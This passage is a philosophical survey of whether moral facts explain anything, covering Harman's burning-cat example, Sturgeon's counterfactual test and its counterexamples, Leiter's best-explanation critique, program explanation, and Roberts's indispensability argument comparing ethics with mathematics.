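The reply would beg the question if it were meant to persuade a sceptic to believe in moral facts. A villager who believes that his neighbour is a witch and that her curse killed his cow will say that the cow would have lived if she had not been a witch. Her witchcraft passes the test given his beliefs, but nobody thinks that this is evidence for witches. Physical theory deserves more trust than the villager's beliefs because it has explained and predicted a great many other things, not because protons pass a test that takes the theory for granted. In the later chapter, Sturgeon suitably limits his conclusion, saying that we have reason to think that evaluative facts cause some of our evaluative beliefs, so long as we are not already sceptics about evaluation.

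Zangwill asks Sturgeon where the background beliefs come from. If the onlooker can recognise wrongdoing only because she already knows a good deal about right and wrong, she cannot have acquired all that knowledge by recognising wrongdoing. Sturgeon replies that inquirers begin with many moral views, from whatever source, and adjust them to one another and to the empirical evidence. If their initial views are near enough to the truth, this process can become reliable and produce knowledge. He says the same about science, where observation depends just as heavily on theory. That conditional claim seems right, but a sceptic will ask why we should think our initial moral views were near enough to the truth.

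### The muzzle flash

A more damaging objection is that one thing can depend on another in the way the test requires without being explained by it. When a gunman shoots someone at night, the gun gives off a flash. We may reason that if there had been no flash, it would have been because he had not fired, and the victim would have lived. So the flash passes the test even though it did not cause the death, since both result from the firing of the gun.

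Viggiano's discussion suggests why this might matter for the cat. He agrees that physicists and moral observers must both rely on background theory, but he thinks the theories are of different kinds. The physicist believes that protons cause trails, so he observes an effect of the thing he reports. The onlooker believes that cruelty makes an act wrong, but the cruelty she sees is not an effect of the wrongness. When we say "If there had been no proton, there would have been no trail", we reason from a missing cause to a missing effect. When we say "If the act had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel", we reason from a missing result to the absence of what would have produced it, as we did with the flash.

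Zangwill points out that not every true counterfactual indicates a causal relationship, and Judith Jarvis Thomson pressed the same objection in 1996. A defender of Sturgeon could answer the muzzle flash counterexample by not applying the test where two effects have a single cause. But to know whether the restricted test applies to the cat, we would first need to know whether the wrongness causes the onlooker's judgment, as the proton causes the physicist's, or whether the two only share a cause, as the flash and the death do. The test was supposed to help us find that out.

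We can test whether a gun's flash helps to kill the victim by fitting a flash suppressor, in which case the victim still dies, or by loading a blank, which produces a flash but no death. Nobody can carry out the first of these experiments on wrongness, even in thought. If cruelty of this sort is necessarily wrong, the children could not have done exactly what they did, for the same reasons and with the same consequences, without doing wrong. The critic therefore can't remove the wrongness and leave the cruelty in place to show that the wrongness plays no part in explaining the judgment. But Sturgeon can't show that it does play a part by pointing out that the onlooker would not have judged an innocent act wrong. That follows once we grant that the act could have been innocent only by not being cruel, and that she was reacting to the cruelty.

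A perverse moral theory on which pointless cruelty is right shows how easy the test is to pass. Anyone who relied on this theory would have to say that if the children's act had not been right, it would not have been cruel, and the onlooker would not have thought it wrong. On those assumptions, the *rightness* of burning the cat passes the test as an explanation of her judging that it is wrong. Zangwill considers an argument of this kind, on which a natural property has the same effects whether it makes an act good or evil, so we seem to have no causal means of telling which it does. He rejects the argument because a parallel one would lead to unacceptable conclusions in other areas. Sturgeon would add that we should run the test with the best moral theory we have, and that the perverse theory is not a serious candidate. He is entitled to say so, but the test cannot supply the reasons for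 preferring our theory to the perverse one.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) contains a counterexample that resembles the cat case more closely than the muzzle flash does. Donald shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room, which is rude, and a tape recorder picks up the sound. If he had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. The rudeness passes the test, but the recorder was obviously responding to the noise. Donald's rudeness consists in shouting in that setting, much as the wrongness of the children's act consists in pointless cruelty. A restriction that exempts joint effects does not help here, because the rudeness is not a separate effect of the shouting, as the flash is of the shot.

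The onlooker still differs from the recorder in an important way. The recorder would have taped the same "Boo!" if Donald had shouted it on stage in a pantomime, where it would not have been rude, and it would have missed a rude gesture. Its response matches the rudeness in one case only by luck. The onlooker would not condemn a vet who hurt a cat to save its life, and she would condemn a boy who quietly stole from a blind man, although the theft looks and sounds nothing like a burning cat. Sturgeon says that a person reasonably sensitive to the difference between right and wrong will have views that vary, "often accurately", from case to case. This pattern is much better evidence for him than the single counterfactual about the cat, because it shows that wrongness is at least a good guide to when she will object, whereas rudeness is not a good guide to what the recorder will tape. An opponent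 can reply that she is responding to pain in one case and to theft in another, and not to the wrongness in either.

### Moral facts as by-products

Harman later objected, in 1986, that even if the onlooker would not have judged an innocent act wrong, the wrongness might be a mere by-product of the facts that cause her judgment. On this view, the cruelty makes the act wrong and also causes her, through her eyes and her upbringing, to judge it wrong, while the wrongness itself has no effect. Philosophers call such a property epiphenomenal. Robert Audi denies that his own view makes moral properties epiphenomenal, because an epiphenomenon, in the older use of the word, is an effect that has no further effects, and cruelty does not *cause* an act to be wrong. But the objection requires only that the base facts, such as the cruelty, settle whether the act is wrong and that the wrongness then makes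 no difference to anything.

Sturgeon replies that this argument would also rule out psychological, biological and social explanations that we accept. Many philosophers think that psychological facts supervene on physical facts about the body and brain. Suppose a man burns his hand and winces. The physical facts on which his pain supervenes are presumably enough to make him wince, yet hardly anyone concludes that the pain didn't help cause the wince. Philosophers disagree about how a supervening property can have effects when its base seems sufficient for them, but most are confident that some supervening properties do. A critic who says that wrongness has no effects because it supervenes on cruelty, but accepts that pain makes people wince, has to explain the difference. The best-known attempt relies on the claim that in ethics, unlike psychology, we already know the base facts and can explain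 the judgment better by citing them.

The comparison with pain shows that supervenience alone does not establish the by-product objection, but it doesn't show that wrongness is like pain. It also helps only realists who think that moral facts cause things. A typical robust realist can agree with Harman that wrongness is a by-product but deny that this is any reason to doubt its existence.

Thomson tries to show directly that moral properties explain nothing. She describes a case in which an evaluative property of a cause plainly has nothing to do with the effect, and argues that Sturgeon's examples closely resemble it. Sturgeon is unconvinced, because Thomson herself says no one would be tempted to cite the evaluative property in her case, whereas people often say that injustice caused a rebellion or that decency held somebody back. This is only weak evidence for his view, since people also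 talk this way loosely, as in Koons's example of the returned wallet.

Zangwill takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what Hitler did, and that people died because Woodworth was no good. But he denies that moral facts ever explain beliefs about those facts, so he rejects the claim that Woodworth's being no good helps to explain DeVoto's opinion of him. Sturgeon finds it odd that Hitler's depravity could shape world history and yet play no part in so small an effect as someone's coming to think him depraved. If the depravity helped to cause the crimes, and the crimes caused the belief, then the depravity seems to have helped to cause the belief too.

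Sturgeon also compares Zangwill's view with the writer Joseph Horowitz's thesis about the conductor Arturo Toscanini. Horowitz argued that Toscanini was a great conductor and that much of the American public believed it, but that his greatness did not explain their belief. He attributed the belief to such things as the promotional skill of David Sarnoff, the president of RCA, and a culturally insecure public's desire for an Old World hero. Horowitz supported this with a great deal of evidence about American culture. Sturgeon remarks that if Zangwill is right, Horowitz did not need that evidence, because no evaluative fact ever explains the corresponding belief.

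This is persuasive about character and achievement, where the evaluative fact seems to produce something people notice, such as Hitler's orders or Toscanini's performances. It is less persuasive about the cat. The wrongness of the act does not produce the flames or the cries, and no intermediate event connects it to the onlooker in the way the trail connects the proton to the physicist. Sturgeon's examples of depravity and fecklessness are therefore stronger than the cat example, which he took from Harman, provided that calling Hitler depraved tells us more about the causes of his conduct than a list of his hatreds and ambitions would.

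If some acts are wrong and the onlooker is fairly good at telling which, then Harman was mistaken to suggest that she would have made the same judgment whatever the moral facts had been. But we would expect the same judgments from her whether the wrongness influences her or only the cruelty does, both if the children had been stroking the cat and in the cases of the vet and the thief. Asking what she would have judged in other cases will not decide between these two hypotheses either.

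## Whether natural facts explain the judgments better

Even if the wrongness of burning the cat passes Sturgeon's test, that shows only that it is relevant to the onlooker's judgment. Relevance isn't enough to justify believing in moral facts because of what they explain. Witchcraft also passed the test for the villager who believed that a curse had killed his cow. We don't share his belief, because anthrax is a better explanation of the cow's death.

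Geoffrey Sayre-McCord applied this distinction to ethics in 1988, and Leiter (2001) relies on it to attack moral explanations in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*. Leiter complains that Harman and Sturgeon led everyone to ask whether moral facts figure in relevant explanations. Inference to the best explanation supports belief only in what the best explanation includes, and he thinks no one had shown that the best explanation of anything includes moral facts.

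An explanation can also mention a fact that it doesn't need. If a bridge collapses under a lorry full of stolen oranges, engineers need to mention the weight of the oranges to explain the collapse, but they don't need to mention the theft. In *The Explanationist Argument for Moral Realism* (2011), Sinclair takes a rough test from Sayre-McCord and others, on which a property is indispensable if giving up the explanation that cites it would be a genuine explanatory loss. Leaving out the theft loses nothing, and Leiter thinks the same is true of leaving out wrongness or injustice.

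### The competition objection

Sturgeon's strongest example was Hitler, whose depravity seemed to explain his orders and, through them, our opinion of him. But Hitler was also a racist and a megalomaniac, and his hatreds, his ambitions and the state he controlled seem enough to explain the orders. Leiter says that if he asked why Hitler acted as he did and was told "He was morally depraved", he would take the answer as a bit of a joke, because it repeats what he wanted explained. He prefers the psychologist Erik Erikson's study of Hitler, which does not appeal to moral facts.

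Leiter is a little unfair here. "He was depraved" does rule out some explanations, such as that Hitler gave the orders under duress or did not understand them. Similarly, Sinclair points out that if we learn that injustice provoked a rebellion, we learn that the rebels were reacting to their conditions and had not been duped by agents provocateurs. But a description of Hitler's hatreds rules out duress and misunderstanding just as well, and it also helps explain why he chose the victims he did.

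Liggins (2016), in *Grounding, explanation, and multiple realization in mathematics and ethics*, gives a general form for objections of this kind. Suppose a realist says that a revolt occurred because the society was unjust. Realists accept that some non-moral fact always makes an unjust society unjust, perhaps a discriminatory legal system. The critic can then say that the revolt occurred because of the legal system, which the realist has already agreed existed. Since the realist claims to have the best explanation, the critic only has to show that it isn't clear that injustice explains the revolt better than the legal system does.

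### Injustice in many forms

The usual reply is that the critic's explanation is too specific. Injustice, like pain, can take many forms. Philosophers call such properties multiply realizable, and they call the particular facts that make a society unjust the realizers of its injustice. In David Brink's example, the injustice of South Africa before 1990 consisted in a particular set of social, economic and legal restrictions, but slightly different restrictions would also have led to protest and instability. Someone who attributes the protests to the exact restrictions in force misses this. Brink concludes that we should cite the injustice, because all the possible sets of restrictions share it.

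The reasoning is familiar from psychology. If Maria takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, she would also have taken it had her neurons been slightly different, provided she still had the belief. A complete description of her neurons would not show this.

Brink's own phrase, though, was "racial oppression", which Sinclair replaces with "injustice" to fit his discussion. I think the original is the better explanation. It covers the same range of possible laws, and it also indicates who was likely to protest and against whom. "Injustice" covers far more, including a tax exemption that unfairly benefits a few hundred landowners, which would probably not have caused mass protests in Soweto. So the pattern in Brink's example is real, but it is not obvious that injustice as such unites it. A realist may say that oppression is itself a moral property. That depends on whether "oppressive"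 is evaluative by its meaning or people merely tend to use it when they disapprove, which is disputed.

Sayre-McCord offers his own regularities, including that honesty engenders trust. Leiter replies that many other things do too. For example, Americans trusted their leaders during the Persian Gulf War despite Vietnam and Watergate, and he would prefer an explanation that covered all such cases. This reply is weak as it stands, because the fact that asbestos causes lung cancer is no reason to doubt that smoking does. Leiter's complaint about exceptions is stronger. Honest people are sometimes distrusted, and a defender who says that honesty engenders trust "other things being equal" should say which other things, since otherwise no counterexample could count against the claim.

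### Program explanation

In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed an account of how a property can help explain an effect even though something else causes it. Suppose the water in a sealed glass jar boils and the jar cracks. A process explanation cites the particular molecules that struck a weak point in the glass and broke the bonds there. We can also say that the jar cracked because the water was boiling, which is a program explanation. The water's temperature ensured that some molecules or other would strike the glass hard enough to crack it, but was not a further cause acting alongside them. From the program explanation we learn that the jar would have cracked even if those particular molecules had gone elsewhere.

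In Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual lower-level realizer brings about the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. The property makes a difference only if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect. Boiling water in a jar may program for the jar's cracking without making a difference to it, because water that isn't boiling could be frozen, and ice can crack a jar too.

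In 2003 Alexander Miller considered, on Sturgeon's behalf, whether moral properties might program for their effects. On this proposal, the injustice of South African society ensured that there would be some restriction harsh enough to provoke protest, and the actual restrictions then provoked it. A realist can therefore agree with the critic that the restrictions caused the protests and still say that injustice explains them, because each explanation includes information that the other omits.

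Miller himself rejected the proposal. He thought that we need program explanations only because we know so little. Someone who knew the position and momentum of every molecule in the jar, and could work out what each would have done, would not need the temperature. The saying "Red sky at night, sailor's delight" is useful to sailors without barometers, but it is not a guide to what the world contains. Miller argued that we should decide which properties exist by asking which ones would figure in the explanations of someone without our limitations, and that moral properties would not be among them.

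Nelson (2006), in *Moral realism and program explanation*, replies that even this ideal knower would lack an explanation. Suppose molecules x, y and z cracked the jar, and u, v and w would have cracked it otherwise. The knower can explain why, without x, y and z, the jar would have cracked under the impact of u, v and w. It follows that the jar would still have cracked. But Nelson denies that the knower has explained why it would still have cracked, because explaining a fact does not always explain what follows from it. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" follows from any fact, but no fact about molecules explains it. He thinks only the temperature explains why the jar would have cracked with or without x, y and z.

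Nelson's principle is correct, but I doubt that it applies to the jar. Arithmetic follows from facts about molecules only because it follows from everything, whereas "the jar would still have cracked" follows from "the jar would still have cracked under the impact of u, v and w" because it is the same claim with a detail removed. Ordinarily, if I explain why a window broke under a hammer blow, I have explained why it broke. Miller (2009), in a reply that shares Nelson's title, also rejects the argument, while Paul Bloomfield defended it. Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety of Moral Realism?*, sides with Miller on different grounds. What would have happened without x, y and z depends partly on what the context requires us to hold fixed. Field argues that someone who knew all the lower-level facts would also know what the context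 required, and so would not need the temperature to explain why the jar would still have cracked.

Program explanation fits moral judgments rather badly, whatever we say about the jar. If an act's wrongness programs for the onlooker's judgment, she would have condemned the act whichever realizer had made it wrong. Most people don't judge this way. An onlooker who condemns children for burning a cat might have smiled and walked on if they had been quietly cheating a younger boy out of his pocket money. Whole societies have watched slave auctions without objecting. A defender can retreat to a narrower property, such as harmfulness, which does go with a recognisable pattern in the moral judgments psychologists have studied. But Harman could readily accept that harm explains the onlooker's judgment.

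### Non-moral facts that are equally general

Liggins uses a mathematical example to argue that the reply from multiple realizability fails even if moral properties do unite varied cases. Suppose a certain set of tiles can't be arranged in a rectangle (not counting a single row). A natural explanation is that the number of tiles is prime. Some philosophers take this to show that numbers exist, since a number appears to be part of the explanation. A critic may instead mention only the tiles, saying that there is a tile, another, another, another, another, and no more. The philosopher who believes in numbers will answer that this is too specific, because seven or eleven tiles couldn't be arranged in a rectangle either.

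But the critic can be general without mentioning numbers. The tiles are, in Liggins's phrase, "primely many". This means that there are two, or three, or five, or seven, and so on without end, where "there are two" means only that there is a tile, another tile, and no more. The tiles are primely many whenever their number is prime, so this description captures everything those cases have in common.

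Liggins then makes the same move in ethics, identifying a fact between a society's being unjust and its having a discriminatory legal system. This is the fact that the society has some feature or other of the kind that realists say makes societies unjust, which he calls having an "alleged realizer of injustice". A critic who doesn't believe in injustice can accept that a society had such a feature, and can say that the revolt occurred because it had one. Since every society that realists call unjust has one of these features, the critic's explanation is as general as the realist's.

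Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, argued that only moral theory could provide this explanation. He thought that no non-moral predicate picks out injustice, because injustice is multiply realizable, and so none could replace "injustice" in the law that injustice causes revolt. Liggins answers that, if Jaegwon Kim and Frank Jackson are right, supervenience guarantees a non-moral predicate that applies to exactly the same things as "injustice", though it may be infinitely long. He adds that the critic's explanation must be as good as the realist's but need not use such a predicate.

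Nobody could compile Liggins's list of alleged realizers without using the concept of injustice. He admits this, but thinks we can use the concept to sort societies without supposing that anything is really unjust. A more serious weakness is that if the features on the list had nothing in common except that realists count them as making for injustice, it would be puzzling that they all tended to produce revolts, and a realist could explain this by injustice itself. A critic should reply that the features do have something else in common, for example that they leave many people poor, humiliated or afraid. If so, that is a better explanation than either injustice or its alleged realizers. I therefore think Liggins's argument shifts the burden to the realist, which is all he claims for it, but a critic who can name the common feature will be in a much stronger position.

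### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

Legal slavery existed for thousands of years and then disappeared from the Americas in little more than a century, ending with Brazil in 1888. In "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of slavery itself, and not only some people's belief that it was wrong, helped to end it. Leiter examines this argument at length because it is about a real historical change and Cohen knows the history.

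Cohen's account of injustice draws on the contractarian philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, on this account, slavery is unjust because it went so completely against slaves' interests that they could never have reasonably agreed to it. That conflict also made slavery hard to sustain, because slaves ran away, worked slowly and sometimes rebelled. A 1791 uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue led to abolition there within a few years, and during the American Civil War hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to the Union lines. So at least some of the facts that made slavery unjust also helped to end it.

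This does not yet show that the injustice did. We can say that slavery conflicted with the interests of slaves without calling it unjust. Leiter suggests that we could define a person's interests as what that person would want under suitable conditions, and a historian can report what people would want without endorsing it. Cohen cannot object that this explanation is too specific, since "it conflicted with their interests" applies to whipping, the sale of children and unpaid labour, in Rome as much as in Virginia. If a slave fled because she wanted to keep her children, adding that she was entitled to keep them does not help explain why she fled.

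Cohen's case looks better for the opponents of slavery who had never been slaves, many of whom had nothing to gain from its abolition. Cohen says that the injustice of slavery partly explains their conviction that it was unjust. Leiter objects that a partial role helps Cohen only if the injustice is part of the best explanation. The historian Thomas Haskell traces the change of opinion to the growth of national and international markets, which altered people's sense of their responsibilities and made slavery more visible to those who lived far from it. Leiter finds it unclear whether Haskell's account requires that slavery really was wrong, or only that people came to believe it was.

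Injustice may help explain the change even though slavery was as unjust in 1600, when few Europeans objected to it, as in 1800, when many did. Jupiter had moons long before Galileo saw them in 1610, and they help explain his belief in them, although his telescope explains its timing. A realist can similarly say that Haskell's markets enabled people to see an injustice that was already there. But someone in Manchester who read about the slave ships learned about chains, disease and drowned captives, and, as in the case of the cat, it is not obvious what the injustice contributed to her reaction beyond what these did.

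### Scope and simplicity

Leiter compares rival explanations by two explanatory virtues, scope and simplicity, using the philosopher Paul Thagard's versions of both. The non-moral explanations of the end of slavery do fairly well on scope, because commercial interests also help explain tariffs and colonial wars, and the desire to escape harsh treatment also helps explain mutinies and prison breaks.

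Slavery, segregation and apartheid seem to show that "Injustice tends to destroy itself" also has wide scope, but they were chosen as examples because they ended. Other injustices, such as caste and the subjection of women, lasted. Leiter cites a classic requirement from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, that an adequate explanation would have let us predict the event if we had known the explanation in time. Someone who knew in 1750 only that slavery was unjust could not have predicted that it would end within 150 years.

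Leiter also describes how historians explain the end of racial segregation in the United States. Black southerners moved north and gained votes that mattered in Congress, black veterans of the Second World War found that segregation kept them from benefits they had earned, and, most importantly, the government wanted to win over Africa and Asia in the Cold War. Adding that segregation was unjust makes the explanation less simple, since it would still need the migration, the veterans and the Cold War, and it is hard to see what the historian gains by adding it.

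A reductive naturalist may object that injustice adds nothing to the historian's account, because it is identical with some natural fact the historian already mentions. Leiter answers that a claim such as "to be right is to maximise utility" is a substantial piece of theory, which we should not accept on explanatory grounds unless it lets us explain more than we could before. This seems fair, although a reductive naturalist might have other grounds for the identification. A nonreductive naturalist can't make this objection.

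Leiter's own rival explanations of moral judgments in general are less impressive. One is Sigmund Freud's theory of conscience, on which children identify with their parents and turn their aggression against themselves. Leiter assumes that this theory is basically true and admits that many people disagree. He also appeals to evolution. W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping others can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene, and benefits them enough to outweigh what the helper loses. This theory has strong support from biology. It may explain why human beings care about one another at all, but it cannot explain why opinion in Britain turned against slavery in the late eighteenth century and not earlier. Leiter adds that even if his explanations failed, we should not accept moral explanations by default, because serious empirical researchers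 have made no use of them.

### Local standards and different levels

Some defenders of moral explanations recommend a "localist turn", on which an explanation has to meet the standards of its own field rather than a single set of criteria for every explanation. If injustice is supposed to explain institutional change, the standards are those of comparative politics, which studies why some regimes fall and others survive. If wrongness is supposed to explain a judgment, the standards are those of psychology. This demand is reasonable but hard to satisfy. A political scientist will want to know how and under what conditions injustice brings about change, and how to tell an unjust regime from one that people merely resent.

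The last of these points suggests testing the claim by comparing two equally resented regimes, one unjust and the other the target of false rumours. If both fall equally quickly, resentment seems to explain their fall, and injustice matters only where it causes resentment. If the unjust regime tends to fall sooner, perhaps because false rumours are easier to correct than real grievances, defenders of moral explanations can point to a difference that resentment does not explain. But the real grievances might explain that difference without the injustice, so the dispute would continue even with better data.

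Peter Railton has proposed the most detailed mechanism. When a society neglects some people's interests, those people recognise what they have in common and put pressure on its institutions, which then tend to move towards what would be rational if everyone's interests counted. Railton identifies what is rational in this sense with what is morally best. A social scientist could investigate the mechanism, but Leiter doubts the identification. Kantians, among others, will reject it, and the mechanism does not seem to need it.

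In an earlier paper, *Moral explanation and the special sciences* (2003), Majors questions whether moral and natural explanations are rivals. Majors argues that if ethical naturalism is true, moral properties are causes provided that the properties of the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics, such as biology and economics) are causes. An economist can explain a bank's collapse by a loss of confidence, even though each withdrawal also has an explanation in terms of neurons and muscles. Rejecting every higher-level explanation that has a lower-level counterpart would therefore go too far, as Sturgeon pointed out in reply to the by-product objection.

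Liggins replies that he is not proposing a ban but challenging the realist to show that a particular moral explanation is better than its rival. An economist may be able to meet such a challenge where a moralist cannot. I would add that many of the rivals to moral explanations are not at a lower level. We can explain the onlooker's judgment by saying that she saw children torturing an animal for fun, without mentioning neurons. Cruelty is as high-level a property as wrongness, and it too can take many forms. Majors may well be right that an explanation in terms of wrongness can coexist with one in terms of brain cells, but that doesn't settle whether wrongness adds anything to an explanation in terms of cruelty.

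## Indispensable explanations and what they commit us to

Realists who answer Harman are usually defending moral facts against the charge that they explain nothing. Some also make a positive case, that evaluative properties must exist because our best explanations can't do without them. Roberts, in *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics*, defends an argument of this kind:

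1. A property is genuine if the best explanation of something has to refer to it.
2. The best explanations of some things have to refer to evaluative properties.
3. So some evaluative properties are genuine.

Evaluative properties include rudeness and cowardice as well as wrongness. Roberts thinks the argument supports irreducibly evaluative properties, which are not identical with any property that can be described in non-evaluative terms.

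Premise 1 gives a sufficient condition for believing in a property, whereas Harman's explanatory requirement gives a necessary one. So if wrongness explained nothing, Harman's requirement would count against believing in it, while Roberts's argument would merely fail to support that belief. Sinclair points out that Miller and Nelson each attribute both conditions to Harman, although Harman's case against moral facts doesn't need the sufficient one.

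Leiter objects that premise 1 begs the question, since some philosophers of science deny that explanatory success is a reason to believe even in electrons. Sinclair answers that the realist can settle for claiming that moral properties are as genuine as charge or temperature, however genuine those are. He also suggests weakening the premise so that a good explanation gives us only *some reason* to believe in a property. What counts as a good explanation depends partly on our own limitations, and other considerations might outweigh that reason.

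Robust realists have mostly avoided this argument because they assumed that the relevant explanations would have to be causal, and they think moral properties cause nothing. Roberts leaves it open whether her explanations are causal, because she thinks philosophers of mathematics have shown how something without causal powers might still explain things.

### The model from mathematics

Platonists believe that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of anyone's mind. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam gave the most influential argument for this view. They argued that we ought to believe in all and only the things that are indispensable to our best scientific theories, that mathematical objects are indispensable to those theories, and that we therefore ought to believe in mathematical objects.

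As it stands, this argument lets Platonists establish their view rather easily, because a number may appear in a theory without explaining anything. If a twelve-tonne lorry breaks a bridge, the weight breaks it, and the number 12 appears only because we measure in tonnes. In pounds it would be about 26,000. Platonists have therefore looked for cases in which the mathematics itself seems to explain something physical.

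Alan Baker introduced the best-known case in 2005, and philosophers have discussed it extensively (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Explanation in Mathematics*). Three species of North American cicada live underground as nymphs and emerge together after 13 or 17 years, depending on the region. Both numbers are prime. An insect does better if its emergence seldom coincides with the cycles of other creatures, such as predators, and a prime period minimizes these coincidences. For example, a predator that peaks every four years could meet a 12-year cicada at every emergence, but a 13-year cicada at only one emergence in four. Rizza (2011), in *Magicicada, mathematical realism and mathematical explanation*, argues that we can give this explanation without positing mathematical objects, while Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, defends the example against other critics.

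Roberts's second example, which comes from Peter Lipton, involves throwing a bundle of sticks into the air so that they spin. If we freeze the scene as they fall, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal while pointing in any compass direction but can be vertical in only one way. If every direction in space is equally likely, about 71 per cent of the sticks will be closer to horizontal than to vertical. We could instead list the forces on each stick, and the list would entail where they all ended up. But it would be useless for the next throw, when the forces would be different and most sticks would again be nearer the horizontal.

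Harman thinks that observation supports mathematics but not ethics, because scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe. Yet he grants in *Ethics and observation* that numbers can no more affect our senses than moral facts can. This weakens one of his reasons for dismissing the wrongness of burning the cat, that it can't affect the onlooker's senses, because the same reasoning would dismiss numbers. His case therefore depends on the claim that we can explain her judgment just as well without the wrongness.

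Some realists draw a more relaxed comparison with mathematics. As *Moral Epistemology* (2012) notes, moral knowledge can look a priori, since nobody designs experiments to find out what people ought to do. These realists say that if we don't worry about how we know about numbers, we needn't worry about how we know about right and wrong. Roberts objects that Platonists do worry about it and work hard to justify their belief in numbers. She thinks realists should do the same and produce the explanations.

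Mathematical explanations may not be well enough understood to serve as a model. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* presents a puzzle about them. If explaining a fact means showing what it depends on, and a purely mathematical fact explains a physical one, then the physical fact apparently depends on something that isn't physical, which is hard to believe.

The cicada example also differs from the moral ones because number theory explains why 13 and 17 work equally well. We can prove that a prime period shares no factor except 1 with any shorter period. We need psychology, rather than moral theory, to explain why injustice provokes revolts or why rudeness annoys people.

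### The rude heckler

Roberts's main example is a variant of the story about rude Donald, who this time shouts "This is utter rubbish" in the middle of a visiting speaker's talk. The audience is embarrassed and annoyed, plausibly because Donald was rude. She offers similar explanations on a larger scale, for example that members of some groups lack self-esteem because they live under degrading institutions.

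According to Roberts, a good explanation discriminates between the features of the situation that explain the outcome and the many that don't. It also generalizes, so that the same features explain what happens in relevantly similar situations. These are at least two of the things a good explanation does, and a property is indispensable if removing it from an explanation would damage either capacity. An explanation of the audience's annoyance that mentioned only Donald's words and how loudly he shouted them would not generalize, because he could have annoyed them just as much with different words or an obscene gesture. His rudeness explains their annoyance in all these cases.

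This is the familiar point that rudeness is multiply realizable. Roberts is more concerned with an opponent who accepts it, and who agrees that the best explanation uses the word "rude", but who denies that the word refers to anything over and above the non-evaluative facts. This opponent can borrow a construction from Frank Jackson:

1. Take one rude act and describe it completely in non-evaluative terms, along with the entire world in which it occurs. Call this description D1.
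2. By supervenience, any act that fits D1 is rude.
3. Not every rude act fits D1, so write a description of the same kind for every other possible rude act: D2, D3 and so on, perhaps without end.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or", and call the result D*.
5. Necessarily, an act is rude if and only if it fits D*.

Jackson adds that predicates which necessarily apply to the same things pick out the same property. It follows that "rude" picks out a property that D* describes in non-evaluative terms. We still need the word in practice, since nobody could write out D*, but using it commits us to nothing new. Jackson's claim about predicates is open to doubt. Every triangle with three equal sides necessarily has three equal angles, and vice versa, yet having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties.

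Roberts argues, without relying on that doubt, that D* explains nothing. Each description in it covers a whole world, including the number of stars and what a farmer in Peru had for breakfast, so D* fails to discriminate between details that matter, such as the shouting, and details that don't, such as the breakfast. It applies to every rude act only because we built it to, and a guarantee that some item on a list will apply isn't an explanation. An endless list of complete physical descriptions of worlds in which people throw sticks would explain just as little about the sticks.

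Roberts is surely right that D* is a terrible explanation. But a terrible description can pick out a property that explains a great deal. Suppose we listed every possible arrangement of molecules in a jar of boiling water. Nobody could use the list to explain why the jar cracked, but we wouldn't conclude that the water's temperature was something over and above the motion of its molecules. But there we also have a short description, "mean kinetic energy", of what the arrangements have in common. Without it, the list would give us little reason to believe in the reduction. Roberts can reasonably ask the reductionist for a similarly short description of rudeness.

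In a paper with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, Jackson argues that there must be something of this kind. We learned the word "rude" from a limited number of examples, and we can apply it to acts unlike any we have met before. We could not do this unless rude acts had something in common that we had picked up on. The reductionist can then say that this common feature is what annoyed Donald's audience. Roberts agrees that there is a common feature, but asks why it has to be non-evaluative. Perhaps all that rude acts have in common is that they are rude, and only someone who shares our evaluative outlook can see the resemblance. In her view, anyone who rules this out is already assuming reductionism.

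For rudeness, at least, a fairly obvious non-evaluative explanation is that Donald broke a convention his audience accepted about how to treat a speaker. This explanation leaves out irrelevant details such as the breakfast, and it generalizes to other words, to gestures, and to countries with different manners. An anthropologist could give it without thinking any better or worse of Donald. It also predicts that members of a parliament where heckling is customary won't be shocked by a heckler. Someone who prefers to cite rudeness will say that heckling isn't rude there, which is probably true, but only because the convention is different. The convention may not capture everything we mean by "rude", but it only needs to explain the audience's annoyance.

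Roberts thinks her opponents face a much harder task. She compares them with nominalists, who deny that mathematical objects exist. Mark Colyvan distinguishes a hard road to nominalism, attempted by Hartry Field, which rewrites science without the mathematics, from an easy road, which keeps the mathematics but denies that it commits us to anything. Joseph Melia defends the easy road on the grounds that we often take back part of what we have said, as in "Everyone came, except Bill". Colyvan replies that this works only when we can say what is left. If Tolkien had announced towards the end of *The Lord of the Rings* that there were no hobbits, his readers would not have known what was supposed to have happened. According to Roberts, someone who keeps "rude" in the explanation but takes back the rudeness must also supply a non-evaluative version, and doing this for every evaluative term would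 amount to producing the true moral theory.

That is a fair demand of a reductionist, who claims that evaluative properties in general are non-evaluative ones. A critic who rejects premise 2 has less to do. If Roberts offers Donald's rudeness as her evidence, the critic has to explain one audience's annoyance without it, but doesn't need a complete theory of rudeness. This is the hard road, but it may be easier when taken one explanation at a time. Roberts's complaint about D* also doesn't apply to every general alternative. Liggins would say that Donald's act had at least one of the features that realists think make acts rude, and that description leaves out irrelevant details such as what anyone had for breakfast.

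### Good explanations without realism

Suppose that some moral explanations really are the best ones available. Sinclair argues that realism still doesn't follow. We say that properties "figure" in explanations, but explanations consist of sentences or statements, and these contain words. What we can observe is that people use moral *predicates* in explanations and find the explanations informative. To reach moral properties, the realist has to add that the predicates refer to them:

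1. We have reason to believe in a property if a predicate figures ineliminably in a good explanation and refers, in that explanation, to the property.
2. Moral predicates figure ineliminably in good explanations, and in those explanations they refer to moral properties.
3. So we have reason to believe in moral properties.

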